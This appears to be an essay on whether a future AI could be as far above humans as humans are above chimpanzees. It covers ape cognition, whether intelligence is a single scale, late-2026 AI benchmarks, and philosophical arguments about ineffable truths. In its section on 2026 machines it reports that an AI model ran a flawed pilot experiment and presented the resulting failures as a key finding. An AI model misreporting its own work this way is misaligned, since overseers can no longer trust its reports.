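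Humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas or orangutans, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. This doesn't establish that the extra neurons explain our ability to do physics. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) describes three studies, in each of which some people had at least twice as many neurons in the cerebral cortex as others. Part of that spread may be counting error. But if people can differ twofold and presumably all learn to talk, a threefold difference between species may not fully explain the difference in their abilities.

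So evolution apparently produced physicists without a new type of brain. It could still have produced a new type of thinking, because more of the same material can make something possible that was impossible before. For example, adding memory to a computer can let it run a program that it couldn't run at all before.

### Nobody derives quantum theory alone

The psychologists Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy imagined a human child growing up alone on a desert island, magically kept alive. They expected the adult's cognitive skills to differ from those of other great apes "perhaps a little, but not very much". Penn and colleagues, who quote the thought experiment, think the skills would differ a lot. But neither view implies that the islander would work out quantum theory. Even the physicists who created it started with calculus, laboratory instruments and several generations of earlier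 results.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich draws on this kind of observation to argue that human brilliance comes from people sharing information in communities and across generations, according to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023). *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023), an academic paper, also denies that it comes from innate brainpower. A contributor to *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online discussion of the analogy, says that most people can learn mathematics but few would have invented Arabic numerals, and cites Henrich's cases of small, isolated societies that forgot how to make complex things such as boats.

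Archaeological evidence fits this account. According to *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* (2026), hunter-gatherers in Central Europe made sequences of signs with roughly as much "information capacity" as the earliest protocuneiform, a forerunner of writing. Writing is only about 5,000 years old. People evidently had much of the brainpower needed for science tens of thousands of years before they had anything like it.

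The chimpanzee argument therefore compares an ape with a person who has had twenty years of schooling. A fairer comparison would give the ape a teacher, and researchers have tried this. Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up with human language around him, could tell "put oil in tomato" from "put tomato in oil". But as *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* (2025) notes, he seems to have struggled with hierarchical syntax, in which phrases sit inside other phrases. Kanzi could not have become a physicist, though a baby from 40,000 years ago presumably could if brought up in a modern city. So while culture explains why the islander knows no physics, something about individual minds must explain why apes learn so little of the culture people offer them.

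### What the newest ape studies add

In 2025 Berthet and colleagues reported in *Science* that wild bonobos combine calls so that one modifies the meaning of the other. In their interpretation, a high hoot means "pay attention to me" and a low hoot means "I am excited", but together they signal that the caller is in distress. That would be a small version of how humans build sentences. The researchers collected 735 observations from 30 bonobos, recording up to 336 features of the circumstances each time. They used a statistical method to map the calls, placing those made in similar circumstances close together, and treated distance on the map as difference in meaning.

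Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026), in *Structure without semantics*, ran the same analysis on random data. About 5 per cent of their simulations should have produced a significant result by chance, but 34.5 per cent did, and 84.3 per cent did when the random data had the same gaps as the original records. They then shuffled the labels on the real calls 10,000 times. In about 26 per cent of the shuffles, the call types were at least as distinct as in the real data. This removes the statistical support for the claim that bonobos combine meanings, but it doesn't show that they can't. Some of the combinations appeared only five times in the records, which is very little data.

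Similar claims about other species face a different objection. *Compositionality in human and animal communication* (2025) describes how other birds mob a predator after a Japanese great tit gives an alert call followed by a recruiting call. The birds may simply be responding to two separate messages, "danger" and "come here". Chimpanzees combine calls into many more sequences than sooty mangabeys do, but *Utterance evolution* (2026) says researchers have not yet shown how much the sequences differ in meaning.

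The evidence on reasoning is stronger. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025), gave chimpanzees a clue to which of two places held food, let them choose, and then gave them a clue to the other place. The chimpanzees generally kept to their first choice if the new clue was weaker and changed their minds if it was stronger, as a formal model of rational belief revision predicts. The first two experiments included 15 chimpanzees, according to an abstract for the ESPP (2026) conference. The abstract also reports that chimpanzees are sensitive to second-order evidence, meaning evidence about how good other evidence is.

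These results narrow the gap, because many people had thought that revising beliefs in this way was uniquely human. They also slightly weaken Penn and colleagues' case for a clean break, since weighing evidence about evidence seems to involve more than a relation between visible things. But the chimpanzees were reasoning about where food was. Nothing in the experiments suggests that they could build a long chain of such inferences or teach it to one another, and the main study that seemed to show bonobos building new meanings out of old ones has not held up.

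### Three readings of the gap

On one reading, humans crossed a threshold by acquiring language and the open-ended ability to combine ideas. The experiments that Penn and colleagues review fit this view, and so does Kanzi's trouble with nested phrases. If so, a mind more intelligent than ours would combine ideas as we do, only faster and at greater length. Many of its thoughts would be ineffable in practice, though perhaps none in principle.

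Penn and colleagues' own theory is slightly less reassuring. It holds that human minds come closer than other animals' minds to a "physical symbol system", an idealized machine that manipulates symbols by rules. Since people only approximate this ideal, another mind could come closer. But humans invented the ideal and computer scientists understand it well, so fully attaining it would not by itself make a mind mysterious.

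Another view is that the difference is one of degree and could continue upward. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, attribute human uniqueness to a general increase in how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts in a given time. They note that other primates have some success in nearly every domain thought to be uniquely human, but fail as tasks get more complex. In one study, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one-stage and two-stage solutions to a puzzle box by watching, but only children learned the three-stage solution.

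They also argue that a difference in degree can become a difference in kind. The OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, illustrates this with the pattern ABAB. An animal that can hold fewer than four items in memory cannot recognize the pattern, however often it sees it. By analogy, a machine with far more capacity than ours might recognize types of patterns we have never noticed. This argument is probably the best scientific support for the idea that a later mind could exceed ours as ours exceeds a chimpanzee's.

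But if chimpanzees fail at quantum theory only because they have too little capacity, they may fail only in practice, as we do with the grains of sand, and the analogy would give us no example of a truth that is ineffable in principle. Cantlon and Piantadosi could reply that capacity determines which rules a mind can learn, so an ape with unlimited memory would hardly have the same mind. But writing already lets humans partly escape the limits of their memory. Mathematicians can work through a long proof without holding all of it in mind, and anyone who loses track of ABAB can write it down.

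On the remaining reading, humans and chimpanzees differ mostly in their societies, not their brains. The danger of being left behind would then come less from a single brilliant mind than from many minds that learn from one another faster than we can follow. In the online discussion, one participant imagines being awake only one day a month while everyone else lives normally, and expects to be overwhelmed after a few waking days. Another argues that a group either accumulates knowledge or doesn't, so AI could only accumulate it faster. Such a gap would resemble the one between a hunter-gatherer and a physicist, which schooling can close. But schooling takes years, so people might be able to learn any particular thing the machines knew and still fall further behind every day.

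The evidence doesn't require choosing among these readings, which may describe different parts of the same history. Gradual growth in capacity could have brought our ancestors to the point where they could learn an open-ended language, after which culture produced most of the further change. Cantlon and Piantadosi say their theory fits well with some versions of the cultural one. Kanzi's case is hard to explain by culture alone, and the neuron counts are evidence against a wholly new organ.

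If that combined history is right, another such step would depend on whether further growth reached another threshold of the same kind. We have only one example to learn from. The author who opened the online discussion observes that chimpanzees do not dominate leopards, although they are presumably cleverer. Among other animals, then, power does not seem to rise steadily with intelligence, and the one dramatic jump came with humans. Another participant remarks that nobody knows where the next threshold is.

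### Can a first step happen twice?

The writer Magnus Vinding makes the most direct attack on the analogy in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*. He argues that humans differ from chimpanzees by two "zero-to-one" steps: symbolic language and technology that improves from one generation to the next. The leap from no physics to physics can happen only once. We can already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so a superior mind could improve the predictions only slightly. Similarly, biologists have already discovered evolution by natural selection, and later refinements are unlikely to matter as much.

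Vinding cites the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they can't understand anything abstractly. Humans can, and they have several sciences of the mind to help them. The writer Ramez Naam gives the extreme example of a computer made from an entire solar system. People could still use physics to work out how much it could compute and how long a signal would take to reach another such computer.

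Vinding is right that this makes our position very different from a chimpanzee's. Chimpanzees have no theory of minds or machines at all, whereas we would know a fair amount about a post-human intelligence before we ever met one. (Vinding also repeats the claim that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, but the argument doesn't need it.)

The best reply to Vinding is that no first step can be repeated, but a different one can still follow. The first nervous system was a zero-to-one change, and language was another that came later. To rule out a further step, Vinding has to show that nothing comparable is left to gain, and the success of our present theories can't show that. A creature with room for three items in memory might be equally satisfied with its grasp of patterns. On Cantlon and Piantadosi's account, ordinary growth in capacity would be enough to produce a new step.

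Naam's example is also weaker than it seems, because someone could know a machine's energy supply and the speed of its signals without following its thoughts. Similarly, someone could know how many calories a physicist eats and how fast her nerves conduct signals without knowing any physics.

So Vinding's critique refutes the claim that we would be as ignorant of a superior mind as chimpanzees are of us, but not the claim that some of its thoughts might be beyond our understanding. The reply shows only that another step is possible. We can say what an animal with too little memory misses when it looks at ABAB, but nobody has named an ability that would be to language what language is to a bonobo's calls. That may be because of Hofweber's "deep ignorance" or because no such ability exists.

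## Is intelligence a single scale with room far above us?

People who say that a future mind could be as far above us as we are above chimpanzees usually picture intelligence as a line that extends past us, with a place for each creature and meaningful distances between them. If minds don't lie on a line, "as far above" has no clear meaning, and the analogy has to be restated before anyone can judge it.

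### Einstein and the village idiot

The best-known version of the scale comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In everyday life, intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. In *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky draws a longer scale, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and a long stretch of line to their right. He places the two humans very close together because their brains have the same parts and differ, at most, by a few "engine tweaks". He adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell which of them was the genius.

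At a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said that Einstein should be way off to the right on this diagram. Yudkowsky was speechless, but the two men may have been measuring different things. Yudkowsky's line shows distance between brain designs. On a line showing achievement in physics, Einstein would be far to the right, and the village idiot and the chimpanzee would both be at zero. Brain design doesn't settle the spacing either. A reader of Overcoming Bias, the blog where the essay first appeared, commented that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, which would put the mouse next to Einstein too.

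Yudkowsky puts examples from science fiction, such as a brain the size of Jupiter, on the right-hand side of the line, and admits they are not evidence. His better argument is that human brains are badly suited to science. They evolved for hunting deer and arguing over the meat, and they need full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. He therefore sees Einstein's achievement as impressive for a human brain, but well short of what a better-suited mind could do.

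It would be surprising if the human brain were the best possible one, so there is very probably room above us. But people understand multiplication and are merely slow at it. Their difficulty with it shows that there is room for more speed and accuracy, but doesn't show that there could be thoughts we couldn't follow.

### Faster, more numerous or better

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind could exceed ours. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in a way that greater speed or more minds alone would not explain.

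Suppose a mind thinks like a person but ten thousand times as fast. In one day it does about 27 years of thinking. If it keeps a notebook, a historian could spend a career studying that day's entries and find no thought that a person couldn't have had. A whole year's notebooks would be incomprehensible in practice, but only because they would contain ten thousand years of thinking.

The same goes for large numbers of thinkers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5.2 directed more than 1,000 AI agents around the clock for eight days. Starting from an empty folder, they produced an operating system that boots on a laptop, with disk drivers, windows and a login screen. Probably nobody will read all of the code, but a competent programmer could study any part of it.

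If a fast mind kept no notebook, people would have serious practical difficulty following its thoughts, but those thoughts would still be of a kind that people can have. Collectives raise a harder problem. A brain is a collection of neurons, none of which understands anything, so a large enough group of minds might also have thoughts that none of its members has. If those thoughts were beyond any human, the group would be a quality superintelligence even though its members were ordinary minds.

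So only a mind of superior quality might be incomprehensible to us in principle. Bostrom makes the idea of such a mind plausible by pointing to people who lack one specific ability. People with congenital amusia, for example, can't recognise or hum simple tunes, though their other abilities are normal. Perhaps all humans lack some talents that another mind could have.

Amusia is in one way a better analogy than the chimpanzee, because people with amusia can talk, read and ask what they are missing. But it supports a weaker conclusion, because they can also read a score, measure the frequencies of the notes and learn why a symphony changes key. They lack an intuitive grasp of music, just as everyone lacks an intuitive grasp of the tesseract. A quality superintelligence would be beyond us in principle only if it could represent things in a way that we can't, and not just if it had a talent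 for noticing them.

### The case against a ladder

In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects the idea that intelligence is a single scale. He says nobody can rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel by intelligence. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do, but is dim in other ways. Kelly thinks a mind consists of many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale, and concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

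He also argues that no single machine will do everything better than we do, because engineers can't optimise every dimension at once. Some machines run faster than people, and others lift more or cut better, but no one machine beats an average person at everything. But trade-offs limit what engineers can do with fixed resources, and a system with more resources can still be better on every dimension. A modern laptop beats one from 1990 at practically every task, although the designers of both had to compromise.

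Kelly's last argument is that every known physical quantity is finite, so intelligence presumably has a limit too, and humans might already be at it. But we can't infer where a limit is from the fact that it exists. The limit on speed, for example, is the speed of light, which is far above the speed of a cheetah, the fastest land animal.

The philosopher Susan Schneider objects to the line for a different reason. She describes "savant systems", which are far better than humans at some things and far worse at others. Her example is chatbots, which already surpass people in several ways but have struggled with tasks as basic as counting. Engineers would have to make them worse at some things to match a normal human. Many people expect AI to progress from narrow skills to human-level general intelligence and then to superintelligence. They could be caught off guard if they wait for a machine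 that behaves just like a person as a warning that superintelligence is near.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop Schneider's critique into a nonlinear model. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. There are vast numbers of both, and a creature can be good with some and hopeless with others. To get a single score, someone would have to sort all the tasks into types and decide how much each type counts. Equally reasonable ways of doing this might give the same system very different scores.

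Chilson and Schwitzgebel also distinguish familiar from strange intelligence. A mind is familiar to the degree that it resembles ours, either outwardly, in how it acts, or inwardly, in the mechanisms it uses. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses, but even octopuses have to find food and mates. They consider AI systems the strangest minds we have met, because these systems have no such needs and run on different hardware. They expect such systems to combine superhuman insight with errors that few humans would make, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle.

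We might fail to understand a mind because it is strange, even if it isn't above us, as with Nagel's bat. Rejecting the idea of a single scale therefore doesn't rule out incomprehensible minds. Kelly rejects that idea, yet his list of possible minds includes one that runs on a quantum computer and whose logic we can't understand.

### Better at everything

A small example with invented scores out of ten shows both the problem with a single score and the main reply to it.

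| | Mathematics | Judgement | Average with equal weights | Average if judgement counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Machine A | 10 | 4 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Machine B | 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.3 |

Whether Machine A is smarter than the person depends on the weights, and the scores don't determine which weights are right. Machine B is better than the person at both tasks, so it ranks higher under any weighting. So a mind that exceeded us on every dimension would be smarter than us in a clear sense, even without a single scale. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence works roughly this way, since it requires superiority in virtually all domains of interest and doesn't add the domains up. Chilson and Schwitzgebel rank minds the same way when they grant that chess programs are narrower than humans by almost any plausible metric.

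Machine B is certainly ahead, but the size of its lead depends on an arbitrary choice of weights. The lead is 3 points with equal weights and 2.3 if judgement counts double. The comparison with chimpanzees is a claim about the size of a lead, so being better at everything isn't enough to support it. Someone who says that a machine will be as far above us as we are above chimpanzees needs to say on which task, and how they are measuring the distance.

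Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI systems that are better than us at some things and worse at others are much more likely than systems that are better at everything. They argue that we will probably keep some advantages as long as AI's architecture differs from ours. A different architecture is likely to produce a different pattern of strengths, but an AI with a different pattern could still at least match us at everything. Pocket calculators, for example, work nothing like brains, and people have no remaining advantage over them at arithmetic.

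### Machines in late 2026

The AI systems of late 2026 are too uneven for a single point on Yudkowsky's line to describe them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, according to Latent Space. Early in 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had scored below 10 per cent on that tier, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The tier is now too easy to separate the best models.

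GPT-6 Astra does much worse on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) puts GPT-6 Astra's score at about 21 per cent. So the same model can solve nearly all of a set of problems that most mathematicians could not solve, but its work is worse than a professional's on about four freelance projects in five.

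Two models with similar overall scores can differ in how well they do particular work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded them by the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number. The index is useful for following progress, but it does not reflect the 17-point gap on these tasks.

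Some of the errors are strange in the way Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Astra's successor solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

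All this supports the critics of the single scale, and Kelly's prediction that no one system would do everything better than us still holds. His reason for it, that abilities trade off against each other, is weaker. If trade-offs were the main obstacle, a model that improved at one kind of work should get worse at another, but Fable 5.2 improved on its predecessor at several very different things. Hindustan Times reports that it went from 56.3 to 69.9 per cent on a programming test and from 27.6 to 64.9 per cent on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot. Mowshowitz's complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra is some evidence for trade-offs, since he had thought models no longer failed in that way.

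AI systems are also improving quickly at the tasks they do badly. When the Remote Labor Index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2. The fact that machines' abilities are uneven now is therefore poor evidence that they will always be worse than us at something.

### Above us in some ways, below us in others

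A mind that is better than ours in some domains and worse in others could still be incomprehensible to us. Squirrels are better than we are at remembering where acorns are buried, but they still can't follow our physics. The chimpanzee analogy requires a decisive lead in only one domain, provided that the lead comes from representing things we can't. The analogy then applies only to particular subjects. A machine's work in some branch of mathematics might be as incomprehensible to us as ours is to chimpanzees, even if the machine were a mediocre graphic designer.

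Our advantages, though, let us improve the machine's work by criticising it, which a squirrel or a chimpanzee can't do with ours. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick told the model that its first version was accurate but joyless, and after more feedback it produced something he thought would have taken people months. The model made each fix in minutes, but it hadn't noticed the problems itself.

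Uneven abilities can also make a mind harder to follow. Mollick had Fable 5.2 write an economics paper, which grew to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. No human has fully checked it. The paper is hard to follow because the model is bad at editing, not because its ideas are too deep. This complicates Hofweber's incommunicability test, because a machine that is brilliant at mathematics but poor at explaining could fail to convey an idea that a better teacher could explain quickly.

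There is little sign so far that the machines' lead comes from new kinds of ideas. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports a study in which 936 AI agents published 936 papers over 12 weeks, mostly on AI itself. In a blind comparison, the agents' papers beat recent human ones on rigour and clarity, but only 20 per cent introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, against 89 per cent of the human papers. A mind as far above us as we are above chimpanzees ought to show the opposite pattern, with many new concepts that its readers found unclear. However, a reviewer who couldn't grasp a new concept might not have recognised it as one.

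## Could there be truths that no human can think or say?

In one of the earlier examples, a superior mind says a short sentence, then adds that no language a human could learn can express it. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about whether this story makes sense.

### Truth and translation

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the American philosopher Donald Davidson (1973) gave the classic argument against the idea that some peoples or periods organise experience so differently from us that their beliefs have no counterparts among ours. He noticed that its defenders tend to undermine it. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for example, held that nobody could "calibrate" the Hopi language with English, and then explained in English what some Hopi sentences meant.

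Davidson thinks there can be no untranslatable languages. A short argument for this is that any evidence that we can't interpret a creature's noises is also evidence that the noises aren't speech, but he admits that this comes close to settling the matter by decree. His longer argument starts by asking what would make untranslatable noises a language. The usual answer is that they fit the facts, or fit experience. Davidson replies that "fitting the facts" adds nothing to "being true", so an alien way of thinking would have to be "largely true but not translatable".

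Davidson then asks whether we understand truth apart from translation. The logician Alfred Tarski required a theory of truth for a language to produce a statement like this for each of the language's sentences: "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Its second half translates the German sentence into the language of the person stating the theory. Davidson regards Tarski's requirement as the best account we have of how people use the notion of truth, and he sees no way to apply that notion to a sentence we can't translate.

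Someone might try to reach an alien language through an intermediate one. For example, Saturnian might translate into English and Plutonian into Saturnian, even though Plutonian doesn't translate into English. Davidson asks how we would know that a Saturnian speaker was translating Plutonian. If she told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood her.

The mind in the opening story is harder for Davidson to dismiss, because we understand nearly everything it tells us. He discusses partial failures of translation. If a friend with good eyesight looks at a ketch and calls it a yawl, a similar kind of boat, we conclude that he uses the word differently, not that he can't see. We can interpret people only if we take them to be mostly right. Davidson infers that nothing could force us to attribute a remaining difference to concepts rather than beliefs. But he grants that a local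 breakdown in translation makes sense if most other translation succeeds.

His argument is therefore strongest against a mind that we can't understand at all, since we would have no reason to think it was using language. It is much weaker against a mind that explains a thousand things clearly and then says that it can't explain the next one, because we could check its earlier explanations to judge whether to believe it.

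### People who stay nine for life

Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in his 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*, where he attacked the view that whatever exists must be something we could conceive. He called this view a form of idealism and wrote that at first sight it "seems crazily self-important" (quoted in Edward 2009, *Nagel on Conceivability*). Something counts as conceivable in this sense if we could learn to conceive it without dramatically better mental faculties. A person who has never seen snow may be unable to think of it falling, but snow still counts because she can learn to.

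Nagel presents the case for this view as an argument that we can think about the inconceivable only through very general ideas, such as existence and truth, and that these apply only to what our ideas of particular kinds of things cover. He answers with the example of people whose mental age stays at nine for life. They understand existence and truth, yet many things exist that they will never conceive. Other beings might likewise understand things that we never will.

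Like people with amusia, they are a better model for us than chimpanzees are, because they can ask what they are missing. They also pose a problem for Davidson's argument. A philosopher among them could argue, as he does, that anything that can't be translated into their language isn't a language. We would know that she was wrong, so we need a reason to think the same argument is sound when we make it.

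Nagel's example assumes that people with a mental age of nine could never learn what the rest of us know. A questioner on the website AskPhilosophers, who says Nagel used Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, suspects that nine-year-olds lack only time and information. The questioner asks what would happen if someone kept a nine-year-old's brain forever and went on learning. If that person eventually understood the equations, nine-year-olds would be unable to understand them only in practice, not in principle.

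Edward objects, on different grounds, that Nagel only explains why people find it intuitive that some things are beyond us. Nagel's opponents already know it is intuitive, but they think they have reasons to believe otherwise. Davidson's reason is his appeal to Tarski, which Nagel never discusses. Edward compares Nagel's approach to arguing against determinism by explaining why people find it natural to believe in free will.

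Edward thinks Nagel could have made a better case with a game of chess. A child who knows the rules is watching when one player resigns. The child asks why, and the players explain that the other side could have forced checkmate in four moves. They show the moves on the board, but the child can't follow. After some tests, they find that the child can follow simple mates but will never be able to follow one like this. The explanation uses only concepts the child already has, such as "king" and "move", so the child isn't missing a concept.

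So a language may be able to express a truth that some of its speakers can't grasp. Davidson and Nagel could then both be right. Perhaps every truth has an English translation, but some translations are too hard for any human to understand. On this view, the superior mind was wrong to say that its sentence had no translation. It could have read the translation aloud, and we would have recognised every word without understanding the sentence.

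The chess example is weaker evidence for unthinkable truths than it seems, because the child can represent every part of the truth in question. Suppose the losing side has thirty legal replies at each of its three turns before the mate, which gives 30 × 30 × 30, or 27,000, possible lines. If the players supplied the winning moves, a patient child with a notebook could play out one line a minute and finish in 450 hours. The child would then know that every line ends in checkmate, but might still not see why. This is verification without understanding, as with the trillion-step proof. It is a real limit, and a superior mind might often run into it when explaining things to us.

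### More facts than sentences

Hofweber looks for truths that we can't represent at all. Two of his arguments came up earlier, one about the honeybee and one about the needs that shaped our minds.

Another of his arguments is mathematical. With the steps filled in, it goes like this:

1. English has a finite number of letters and other marks, and every English sentence has a finite length.
2. We can therefore put all possible sentences in one list, with the shortest first and those of equal length in alphabetical order. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27 strings of one character, 729 of two and 19,683 of three. Each length has only finitely many strings, so every sentence has a numbered place somewhere in the list. Mathematicians call such a collection countable.
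3. The real numbers, which include all the endless decimals, are not countable. Given any numbered list of them, we can construct a decimal that differs from the first number in its first digit, from the second number in its second digit, and so on. That decimal is a real number, but it isn't on the list.
4. For every real number *r*, there is the fact that *r* is a real number, and each of these facts is different.
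5. So there are more facts than English sentences.

One objection is that the same sentence can state different facts on different occasions, as "I'll have another one of those" does. Hofweber agrees, but doubts that this helps much with real numbers, which nobody can point at. He adds that the argument works however many facts we can state, because some set always has more members than that, and it is a fact about each member that it belongs to the set.

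The argument proves only that we lack names for most real numbers, not that our minds are of the wrong kind. Hofweber's incommunicability test lets an alien supply names for objects. The alien could call any of the nameless numbers "Fred", and we could then say that Fred is a real number. Hofweber concludes that arguments of this type fail once names can be supplied this way.

Hofweber also asks why the facts that hold and the facts we can represent should be exactly the same. They seem to be different things, so a perfect match would need an explanation. If the world shaped our minds, that would explain why our thoughts are often accurate, but not why they should cover everything. Another possible explanation is that our minds shaped the world, but electrons would have existed without people. Without an explanation, Hofweber says, we should expect a mismatch. This is a good argument as long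 as no other explanation turns up. If Deutsch is right that people have a general-purpose ability to represent things, that could be the explanation.

Hofweber thinks the mismatch most likely lies in the structure of our sentences. Many sentences attribute a property to an object, such as "the glass is wet". "The glass broke because it fell" is different, since "because" joins two complete statements. A creature with no way to express "because" could list every event in history but couldn't say why any of them happened. We may not have every word of this kind, and the superior mind's short sentence might depend on one we lack, as different from "because" as "because" is from "and".

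### Why we might not notice

If we lack a whole kind of sentence, we might expect to keep running into things we can't describe. In *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation*, Hofweber (2016) imagines a creature that can represent only things whose English names begin with "b". It would notice its limits all the time, since it could think about a bee, for instance, but not about the flower the bee had landed on.

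A creature that knows only the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, but can subtract, might notice its limits too, because it can ask what 4 − 7 is but can't state the answer. The whole-number creature described earlier also has the negative numbers, so it can state the answer. Hofweber says that it has "question–answer completeness", because it can state the answer to every question it can ask.

The creature doesn't notice that fractions are missing, because it has no concept of division and so can't ask what 1 ÷ 2 is. The whole numbers are a smaller system inside the rational numbers, which include the fractions, and adding, subtracting or multiplying whole numbers always gives another whole number. Mathematicians call such a system a sub-algebra, which gives the sub-algebra hypothesis its name. In our case, the questions "what caused it?" and "what explains it?" would take the place of addition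 and subtraction.

If the creature were given the number ½, as suggested earlier, it could reach 1½ by adding and ¼ by multiplying. But it would never reach ⅓ unless it also learned to divide. By analogy, one new concept from a superior mind might let us understand a large new area while others remained beyond us.

Hofweber admits that our situation can't be exactly like the creature's, because we can ask "What are all the ineffable truths?" and can't state the answer. He also suggests that a closed system would be a stable stopping point in a mind's development, since the mind would have little need to go further. This could explain why evolution might have left us with a limit that never bothers us.

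The history of mathematics is some evidence against the hypothesis. People who could subtract but had no negative numbers were in the position of the creature puzzled by 4 − 7. Mathematicians eventually added the numbers they needed, and did so again when they wanted a square root of −1. Our minds seem more able to notice gaps and fill them than minds in a closed system would be. Hofweber could reply that all this growth took place inside a larger system that we can't leave. That may be so, but if every new concept turns out to have been inside the system all along, no discovery could count against the hypothesis.

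He says we have reasons to believe in ineffable facts, so his hypothesis is more than a doubt that nobody can rule out. He contrasts it with the possibility that the room is full of invisible people, which we have no reason to believe. The hypothesis is therefore only as strong as the reasons for it.

Even if there are truths that no human can think or say, a superior mind could correct some of our largest mistakes. We might ask whether everything is material, and it might truthfully answer "no". We would understand that answer, and it would matter a great deal to us. But if we then asked what else there is, the mind might be unable to give an answer we could understand.

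### The case that nothing is ineffable

Hofweber's arguments for ineffable facts all assume that facts are simply there, like stars, and that a mind can represent more or fewer of them. He goes on to question this assumption. His alternative, the internalism mentioned earlier, starts from how we use words like "something" and "everything".

If a girl wants a unicorn, she wants something, even though there are no unicorns. So "something" doesn't always mean a thing that exists. Sometimes it just stands in for any phrase that could complete the sentence. "Everything exists" also has two readings. It is true if it is about all the things there are, but false if we can replace "everything" with any name, because then it implies that Santa Claus exists.

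Hofweber thinks "everything" works in this second way when we talk about facts. "We can state everything" is then short for an endless list: we can state that snow is white, we can state that grass is green, and so on through every sentence of our language. Each item is true, because we state the fact in question when we list it. It follows that we can state everything, and that no alien could state more. The only complication is objects we have no names for, which Hofweber handles by adding variables that can stand for any object.

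This may look like a trick, as if a man proved that he owns everything by using "everything" to mean only his own possessions. Hofweber replies that the man leaves out things that exist, whereas internalism leaves nothing out, because there is no larger stock of facts. We might restate the worry by imagining alien inscriptions that we can't translate. Hofweber answers that, if internalism is true, such inscriptions don't express anything. Or we might suppose that the aliens have something else in place of truth, called truth*. He allows that they may be better at truth* than we are, but says that this wouldn't limit which facts we can represent.

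Hofweber calls the resulting view conceptual idealism. It holds that the range of things anyone could say about electrons depends on us, but the electrons themselves don't, and we don't decide which statements about them are true. Davidson reached a similar conclusion from his theory of meaning, while Hofweber bases his on how people talk about facts. He therefore considers the question largely empirical, to be settled by studying language. Since he has argued for internalism in other work, he sides with the view that nothing is ineffable.

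This conclusion is less comforting than it sounds. Suppose the people who stay nine for life speak a simple language of their own, in which nobody can state Maxwell's equations. By Hofweber's reasoning, they could truthfully say in that language that they can state everything. We would still think they were missing something. A superior mind could think the same about us, though on Hofweber's view we could not truthfully report its thought by saying that we miss some facts.

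Hofweber also concedes more than he suggests by allowing for truth*. If a superior mind used truths* to design an engine, learning that truths* aren't truths wouldn't help us follow the design. Under internalism, the mind's short sentence states no fact if we can't translate it, but the mind might still use the sentence to do things that we could neither do nor understand.

### Languages that work differently

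The philosopher Matti Eklund asks what kinds of language are possible, whether or not anybody speaks them. In *Three Kinds of Alienness* (2024), he describes an explorer who visits a distant planet whose inhabitants have successful science and advanced technology. Their language has no nouns, verbs or adjectives, and its words don't fit any of our other categories either. The explorer learns it and teaches some of the inhabitants our language. These students learn when to use our sentences, but can't believe that any of them could be true, because they find it incredible that reality contains objects with properties.

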